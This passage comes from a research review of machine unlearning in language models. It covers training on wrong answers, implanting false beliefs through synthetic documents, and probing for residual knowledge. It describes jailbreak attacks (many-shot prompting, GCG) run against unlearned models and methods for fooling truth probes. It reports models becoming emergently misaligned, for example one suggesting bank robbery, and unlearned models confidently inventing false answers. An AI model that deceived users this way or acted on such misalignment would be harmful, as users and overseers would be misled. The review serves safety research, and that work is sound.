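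Gradient ascent left the clause's pattern almost unchanged, with a cosine distance from the original of at most 0.002 (0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated). Training on the other clauses alone then restored recognition of the forgotten one in 46% of runs, even though the clauses had no inputs in common. When some clauses shared inputs, this rose to 83%. The weights moved back along almost exactly the same line that unlearning had moved them, so random drift is an unlikely explanation. The retraining test found a similar recovery at larger scale in Llama 3.

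Distillation gave different results, though it is close to retraining from scratch. It trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on data without the target clause. The new network did not resemble the original pattern, and training it on the other clauses never restored the missing one when the clauses had no inputs in common.

### Probes of unlearned language models

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used the logit lens to compare unlearning at different depths. Unlearning at layer 30 left the forget-set answers as readable as before, with an English score of 29.39% before and 29.42% after. Unlearning at layer 2 damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep, and the score for retained facts in Hindi fell from 30.05% to 3.47%. A fall in readability can therefore reflect general damage, so internal tests need a retain set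 just as output tests do. The paper's comparison is about which layers to change, so it doesn't show what training on wrong answers would do.

Other work tries to measure what remains after unlearning. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests whether unlearned information can be restored with sparse autoencoders, tools that split activations into more interpretable features. It finds that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress information, which stays recoverable in intermediate layers. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) defines residual knowledge as information about the forgotten data that the original and unlearned models still share. This resembles Deeb and Roger's mutual information, but it compares two models rather than measuring whether the weights depend on the true answer. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) looks for signs of suppression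 in the geometry of activations, and its tests include gradient ascent, NPO and DPO. Results for most methods, or for these three methods, can't replace a test of RIA.

Such a test would take fairly little compute, but dates complicate it. If all four years begin with the same token, "197", finding that token in a middle layer would not distinguish them. The researcher would have to include "197" in the prompt and look for "5", or use facts with one-token answers, as Patil and colleagues did. It would also help to compare 1975 with years that RIA never taught, such as 1976, and to repeat the test on a model that never learned the fact, as a control. If 1975 stood out in the middle layers of the RIA model but not in those of the control, the fact would almost certainly still be in the weights.

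## Training on false documents instead of false options

RIA does little to teach the model any particular false year, because each appears in one short sentence that two others contradict. Perhaps correct answers survive because RIA teaches the false ones so weakly. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) teaches a falsehood much more thoroughly. A language model writes thousands of documents that presuppose one false claim, and the target model trains on them as if they were ordinary web text.

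### Writing 40,000 documents about one claim

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, start from a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. They break it into key facts, and for each fact a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, plans specific documents, writes them and revises them to remove inconsistencies. For the false claim of a coronation in 1978, the universe context might describe a three-year regency after Franco's death, and the documents might include a school timeline, an obituary and a guide to Madrid's palaces.

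Most of their experiments used 40,000 documents to teach one claim to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also used 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of about 20 million tokens. RIA's three sentences about Juan Carlos total perhaps 40 tokens.

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents matter. Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim more directly helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, generating them from more distinct prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made the model much more likely to apply the claim in other contexts. RIA's training data has neither the consistency and directness nor the variety that helped here.

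Warnings inside the documents had surprisingly little effect. When each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false, the model still adopted the more plausible claims. The notice weakened its belief in only the most absurd ones.

### One false year or three

Suppose every document gives 1978, instead of the correct 1975, as the year of Juan Carlos's accession. The loss on the year is then lowest when the model gives 1978 a probability of 1, whereas RIA's optimum gives each of the three wrong years 1/3. The gradient on the correct year's logit is $p_c$ in both cases, so training on a single false year does not lower the logit for 1975 any more strongly than RIA does. Any advantage of false documents has to come from the supporting material or from the larger amount of training.

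A single falsehood would, however, reveal less about the truth. If the developer picks one of the three wrong years at random and the model learns it perfectly, a reader who recognises it as planted can rule out only that year. If all four options were equally likely beforehand, the weights reveal

$$\log_2 4 - \log_2 3 \approx 0.42 \text{ bits}$$

compared with the full 2 bits at RIA's optimum. The reader's chance of guessing correctly rises from 25% to 33%, not to 100%. The model would also give the same wrong year every time, while an RIA model's answers would vary and might make a user suspicious.

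This calculation assumes that nothing remains of the original fact. A real model might still rank 1975 second. Error injection also teaches a single false answer, and it often left the true answer readable in the model's middle layers.

### The unlearning demonstration

Wang and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, tried SDF as an unlearning method on four hazardous topics: making ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail and breaking into a high-security biological laboratory. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about these topics, then tried to extract the true information with jailbreaks.

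The first jailbreak was a prompt with 400 examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. It worked on the original and the fine-tuned models, but the fine-tuned models almost always gave the false information. The second, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. After 250 search steps, it had failed on the original model but worked on the fine-tuned ones, which gave the false information 100% of the time. One fine-tuned model's instructions for a Molotov cocktail called for orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint leaves.

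The training did little damage elsewhere. The models trained on ricin and methamphetamine scored no lower on college chemistry questions. The safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90. This drop and the success of the second jailbreak suggest that the fine-tuning slightly weakened the model's refusals.

These attacks are a poor test of whether the old knowledge is gone. A jailbreak gets past a refusal and reveals the answer the model is most likely to give. If the false recipe has displaced the true one, that answer will be false even if the model still knows the true recipe. An attacker who noticed that orange juice doesn't burn could reject the recipe and ask for another, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. They list cross-checking the model's answers among the attacks that still need study.

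They also did not run a retraining test, although they did fine-tune models with other implanted claims on worked mathematics problems, which did not weaken the claims. That rules out the most fragile kind of suppression, but training on mathematics does not push the model to stop asserting a false claim about something else. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter test, which is to fine-tune a model to distinguish its true beliefs from the inserted ones. A researcher could train the model on half of the false claims and test it on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger split their facts into T and V. If the model did no better than chance on the second half, that would be much stronger evidence than surviving a jailbreak.

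### Measuring the depth of a belief

Both groups use "belief" to mean behaviour. A model believes a claim if it acts consistently with it across many contexts. Slocum and colleagues measured how far this extends for 24 false claims, which they implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four categories:

| Category | Example of a false claim | What the model already knows |
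|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

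A false accession date is most like the second category. Basic science doesn't rule out 1978, but the model was trained on text that gives the year as 1975.

They compared SDF with two other ways of introducing a claim. One was a persuasive system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The other was AlphaEdit, a model-editing method that, like ROME, makes targeted changes to the weights.

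Slocum and colleagues first tested generality, meaning whether the model applies the false claim in tasks that don't mention it. For instance, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses. SDF and prompting usually passed, except on egregious claims in the practical tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

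The researchers next tested how robust the implanted claims were. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that asserted the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. One claim was that Kansas voters had approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when in fact they rejected it. When warned about false training, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model gave the true result. Overall, models usually kept the claims implanted through SDF, except for some egregious ones, and often abandoned the claims given in prompts.

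More reasoning did not help the model recover the truth either. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to 1,200 tokens to question six implanted claims. It changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. They point out that these models may not have been trained to question their own factual beliefs, so a future model might do better.

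Most unlearning studies demonstrate less robustness than this, but these attacks test only what the model asserts under pressure. None of them trains the model on related true facts, and that training brought the answers back after RIA.

### Truth probes and their limits

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with truth probes, which predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They trained a probe on general knowledge questions, then applied it to pairs of statements, each made up of an implanted claim and the fact it replaced. After SDF, the probe usually labelled the implanted claim true and the fact false, except for the most egregious claims.

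Prompting produced the same reversal without changing any weights, so the prompted model must still have had the original fact. Passing an ordinary truth probe therefore can't show that training removed the fact, and neither can passing the generality tests, which prompted models also passed.

The two methods gave different results on a stricter probe. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had left alone. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the last, repeating this for each topic. They included the true claims to stop the probe from simply detecting synthetic training material. This resembles the retraining test in that the probe is trained on some facts and tested on others, but the probe can use only one direction in the activations and can't change the model.

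The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The pre-cutoff result is the relevant evidence about unlearning, because the model had never learned what really happened in the later events and so had no knowledge to displace. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true claims out of the probe's training, it detected more of the pre-cutoff falsehoods, although two still largely passed as true.

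Even for those claims, the original fact may survive in a form that a linear probe can't read. The model may also believe a claim that is detectable. The stricter probe relied partly on features for falsehoods and hypothetical scenarios, and partly on features for what is normal or typical. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text does, so the probe may have responded to their style.

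### Why implausible claims stay brittle

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the easiest to dislodge. Wang and colleagues had found the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when they showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. The training had changed the model's default answer without removing the knowledge it needed to identify the true law.

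Before any training, Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how probable the original model found each of the 24 false claims. These probabilities explained about 60% of the variation in results between claims on most of their tests ($r^2$ near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted the results less well.

They don't establish a mechanism, but a likely one is that many other facts support a basic fact. An inverse cube law of gravity would change the orbits of the planets, the length of the year and much else. The universe context can explain away some of these consequences, but the model has learned far more physics than the documents can cover, and it can use the rest to infer that the claim is false. A golfer's decision in 2022 has few such connections. The year of Juan Carlos's accession has some, such as Franco's death two days earlier,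 so a false year might need a consistent story around it.

The amount and variety of training text matter too. The model typically began to adopt claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and its adoption of the egregious ones kept increasing beyond that. One implausible claim was that human reviewers always ignore code below a certain comment. With the same number of training steps, the model's agreement with this claim was 80% when it trained on 40,000 different documents and 50% when it trained on 2,000 repeated ones.

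The weight changes themselves can be very simple. Slocum and colleagues normally trained low-rank adapters, which leave each original weight matrix $W$ in place and add a restricted correction. With the smallest possible adapter, of rank 1, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. For any input at right angles to $a$, the output is exactly what it was before. An adapter this small implanted claims strongly after ten passes through the documents. A rank-1 change could still erase a single fact, so this doesn't prove that the old facts survived, but a convincing new belief evidently doesn't require extensive rewriting of the weights.

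Later work has mostly examined how far an implanted claim spreads. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones, while an 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept unrelated beliefs but did not always update related ones. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) studies the effect of SDF on related questions and practical tasks. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) instead uses synthetic documents to teach a model about the specification it is supposed to follow. None of these papers uses retraining to test SDF as an unlearning method.

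### Corrupting a biology corpus

*Deep Ignorance* tried false documents on a much broader subject, with disappointing results. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 biology papers that accompany WMDP. The "weakly" corrupted version had changes that a non-expert was not meant to notice. For the "strongly" corrupted version, Claude altered the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of pretraining for models with 6.9 billion parameters.

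They found no compelling evidence that adding the false documents improved on filtering hazardous biology out of the training data alone. Models trained on the documents seemed to learn the subject slightly more slowly when an attacker later fine-tuned them on it. But training filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the hazardous-biology questions.

The researchers suggest that the false documents still made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately failed to teach the models a coherent set of false beliefs. The weakly corrupted papers may also have kept many true statements, since a rewrite that has to look natural can't change everything.

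This experiment doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues' demonstration. The filtered models had little hazardous knowledge to displace, so the comparison mainly tested whether falsehoods add protection when most of that knowledge is already missing. Wang and colleagues also wrote many consistent documents about each false claim. The corrupted corpus was closer to RIA, with many separate falsehoods and little support for each.

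Generating 40,000 documents for every fact would be expensive, though not impossible. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating that many at about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the 785 questions in the Years data, that comes to 31.4 million documents, 15.7 billion tokens and about $63,000, before any training. Fewer documents might suffice for plausible claims such as dates. But the universe contexts would also have to agree with one another, and Slocum and colleagues implanted at most 40 claims in one model, half of them true.

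### Filtering the data before pretraining

Filtering avoids the problem of removing knowledge by keeping the model from learning it. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* first searched each document for terms from a list of hazardous-biology vocabulary. The strict version discarded every document with at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version passed flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which could keep harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

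They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the original WMDP biology papers. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after pretraining could withstand. Those defences included circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

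This attack teaches the model the material it lacks, which the retraining test does not do, so the resistance is more impressive. By design, filtering also comes close to meeting Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, since the weights could depend on a discarded fact only through documents the filter missed or other knowledge that implies the fact.

Anthropic has also worked on filtering pretraining data, and cites Deeb and Roger on how hard it is to remove harmful information afterwards. Filtering can't help with a model that already exists, and it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on hazardous-biology questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

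## What else changes when a model is trained on wrong answers

Deeb and Roger measured one side effect of RIA, the loss of accuracy on retained questions. Nobody seems to have tested an RIA model for other side effects, so the evidence on them comes from related methods.

### False answers and honest users

A model that had learned RIA's false statements would tell a history student that Juan Carlos became king in 1978, with no sign that anything was wrong. Sun and colleagues saw similar answers from WHP+, the name-swapping method. When they asked what position the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach held in Berlin, the model answered that he had been Chancellor of Germany.

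*Unlearners Can Lie* treats made-up answers as a failure of honesty. It defines an honest unlearned model as one that stays capable and honest on retained knowledge, lacks the forgotten knowledge, and consistently admits this. A model is dishonest if it confidently reproduces the forgotten fact, makes up a substitute, or says it doesn't know but drops that claim when the user rewords the question. RIA trains the model to give substitutes, so a model that learned them perfectly would count as dishonest under this definition.

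A developer worried about misuse might still prefer a wrong answer to a refusal. After a refusal, an attacker may suspect that the model has the information and try a jailbreak, while a plausible false recipe might waste the attacker's time. That advantage disappears if the attacker checks the answer, and RIA makes checking easier because its three wrong options can lead the model to give different answers on different attempts.

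Honest users ask about the same subjects and have less reason to doubt the answers. In one example from *Unlearners Can Lie*, a model unlearned with RMU invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. A patient could act on that description, whereas a refusal would send them to another source. False answers are therefore easiest to justify for dangerous procedures that few people have a legitimate reason to ask about. For historical dates or personal records, a false answer protects little more than a refusal does, and it can spread falsehoods about real people.

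Unlearning methods that don't train on false answers can also produce them, as RMU's invented description shows. An automated comparison in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) led to similar hypotheses about another unlearned model, including that it fabricates more, contradicts itself within an answer and declines to answer less often.

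### Measuring refusals, and the ReVa remedy

To measure honesty on forgotten subjects, the researchers behind *Unlearners Can Lie* asked open-ended questions based on WMDP's biology set and counted explicit refusals. After each refusal they asked whether the model was really sure that it didn't know. The main score is the share of questions on which the model refused and then kept to its position:

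$$\text{stable refusals} = \text{refusal rate} \times \text{share of refusals maintained}$$

These are the results for Zephyr-7B. BLUR is an extension of RMU, and the "maximum entropy" method trains the model to be uncertain about forgotten text.

| Method | Refused at first | Refused and maintained it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.6% | 3.1% |
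| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then training on "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

The original model had little need to refuse because it could answer many of the questions correctly. RMU removed that ability but did not make the model more likely to state that it could not answer.

Training on "I don't know" without RMU mostly hid the knowledge. Llama 3 8B still answered 70.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after this training, compared with 71.1% before.

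Methods based on gradient ascent gave a misleading impression of honesty. Given "I don't know" as a fifth option, the NPO version of Llama 3 8B chose it 71.0% of the time. But it chose an irrelevant sentence in the same position 71.1% of the time, so it was choosing the position rather than expressing doubt. The NPO version of Zephyr also lost most of its general knowledge, answering 53 questions correctly on a test where the original model answered 1,591 correctly.

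ReVa, the proposed remedy, starts with a model that RMU has already changed. The researchers ask it 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith from Springfield has, and instruct it to admit when it doesn't know. They average the model's activations just before it replies to get a "refusal vector" $r$. Further training then moves the activations on forget-set text towards $r$, where RMU would use a random direction:

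$$L_{\text{ReVa}} = \sum_t \left\lVert h(t) - c\,r \right\rVert^2$$

A retain term protects the model's performance on other text, as in RMU. After ReVa, Zephyr scored 30.6% on the biology questions and 57.6% on MMLU, close to its original 58.5%. But it rarely chose "I don't know" in multiple-choice questions, and its refusal rate fell from 64% to 25% under repeated questioning in a five-round test.

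The follow-up question also has a weakness as a test. It asks for a yes or no, and "yes" counts as maintaining the refusal, so a model that says yes to everything, as WHP+ tends to, would look perfectly consistent whenever it had refused at first.

ReVa might not work after RIA. When applied to the original Zephyr, without RMU, it left accuracy at 64.7% and the refusal rate at 2.4%, so it seems to need a model whose activations on the subject are already disrupted. The researchers also did not retrain ReVa models to test whether the facts came back. Retraining restores much of the knowledge that RMU suppresses. If the facts are still in a ReVa model's weights, its answer of "I don't know" is not entirely honest either.

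### Damage near the forgotten facts

Training on false statements can also change a model's answers about facts it was not meant to forget. Sun and colleagues used WHP+ to make a model forget Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau, a village in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. When they then asked where Rantzau was, the model answered New York State. They trace the error to a training passage that replaced Germany with the United States. The DF-MCQ model, which had learned to spread probability evenly across the possible answers instead of asserting a false one, still placed Rantzau correctly.

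This is a single example, and RIA should be less prone to this particular error because each of its statements changes only one fact. But a model could reconcile a false accession date with its other knowledge by changing the dates of related events, such as Franco's death.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of damage on a larger scale. It used Wikipedia to generate 352,961 multiple-choice questions at varying distances from 584 topics in hazardous biology, then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. With every method, accuracy fell more on subjects close to the target than on distant ones. The exact pattern differed between methods, but each method's pattern was nearly the same on three other models. Results for other methods therefore can't show how far RIA's damage would spread, but a single RIA run on a small model might give a good idea.

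An average over all retained questions can hide such damage. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 57%, the largest drop that Deeb and Roger allowed in their main results. The model might have become slightly worse at everything, or it might have dropped to chance on one neighbouring subject that makes up about 9% of the questions.

Sometimes the model keeps the neighbouring knowledge but can't use it in certain contexts. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, put a WMDP question in front of each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. An RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.4%. In another test, it named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced "This is a saaaa" when the prompt began with a preface about biosecurity. Their method, which moves activations on forgotten text towards those of nearby retained text, scored 43.0% on the paired questions. RMU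 is designed to scramble activations on hazardous text, so some spillover is unsurprising. RIA doesn't do this, and its spillover might instead be more false dates after a question about Spanish history.

### Wrong answers and emergent misalignment

Training a model on wrong answers can affect behaviour unrelated to those answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether incorrect answers in other fields had the same effect.

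They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For every question they generated a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one, and they fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They gave the models 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers from any of the eight fields made the models misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

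Their explanation is that the model has learned many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Making such a character more active is one way to make wrong answers more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviors more likely. They found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations that supports this account. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

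Bad medical or financial advice can hurt people, but false dates mostly don't. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to RIA by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. At the mildest level, an answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and at the most extreme, floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

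The models gave wrong answers in free text but still gave the correct ones higher probability on multiple-choice questions. The training had displaced the correct answers without removing them, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. They tested this by teaching the model a false version of each of 12 recent events, one at a time, and using a truth probe to measure how strongly it still represented the real outcome. The more strongly the model still represented the real outcome, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

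They also taught each falsehood in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the false claim, and the other came from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. RIA's training data is more like the first set, because it contradicts what the model knows without offering a consistent alternative. If the explanation is right, RIA's failure to remove facts could make misbehaviour more likely.

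RIA may have a smaller effect because its wrong options are usually plausible, like the mildest level in the mathematics experiment, and its training texts are plain statements instead of an assistant's replies to a user. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the format of the training data matters a great deal, and that misbehaviour was strongest on prompts whose internal representations were close to those of the training data (the correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 settings). Sentences about coronations are presumably far from a request for quick money. The explanation based on inconsistency is also uncertain, because the two sets of answers in *Knowingly Wrong* differed in wording as well as in how well the model came to believe them.

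### Whether retain data would prevent it

A model can reduce its loss on false statements by learning each one or by becoming more likely to produce false statements in general. The second change makes accurate text less probable, so a retain term that includes accurate text penalises it. Learning a single false statement, such as that a particular coronation took place in 1978, barely increases the loss on the retain set. Mixing in retain data should therefore favour learning the individual statements.

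Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this with harmful training data instead of unlearning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or bad advice, with and without an extra 5% of harmless conversations. They also tried a KL penalty, which limits how far the model's predictions on the training data move from its original ones. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions, from one run each.

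| Harmful training data | No protection | 5% harmless conversations | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

With the harmless conversations, the model still learned the bad advice itself about as well as before. The KL penalty interfered with that learning and would probably interfere with RIA too, because RIA has to change the model's predictions on its training sentences.

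The educational web pages in Deeb and Roger's retain set may protect a chat model less well, because the model could become a worse assistant while still predicting web pages almost as well. Adding ordinary conversations to the retain set would be a simple precaution.

Even the right retain data might only hide the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained mostly on insecure code and partly on harmless conversations behaved well unless the prompt asked for answers formatted like code.

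Correcting the model afterwards may not be a reliable fix either. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reduced misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such rapid recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

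Only one study seems to have tested whether unlearning itself can spread misbehaviour. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) made models unlearn their refusals on one subject and found that they also refused less on others. Retain data only partly corrected this. The experiment removed a safety behaviour, so it is weak evidence about the effects of unlearning facts.

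A direct test of RIA would need a chat model and a control trained on the same sentences with the true dates. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that some test questions should be about Spanish kings and twentieth-century dates, because a model that behaves well on general questions might still misbehave on those.
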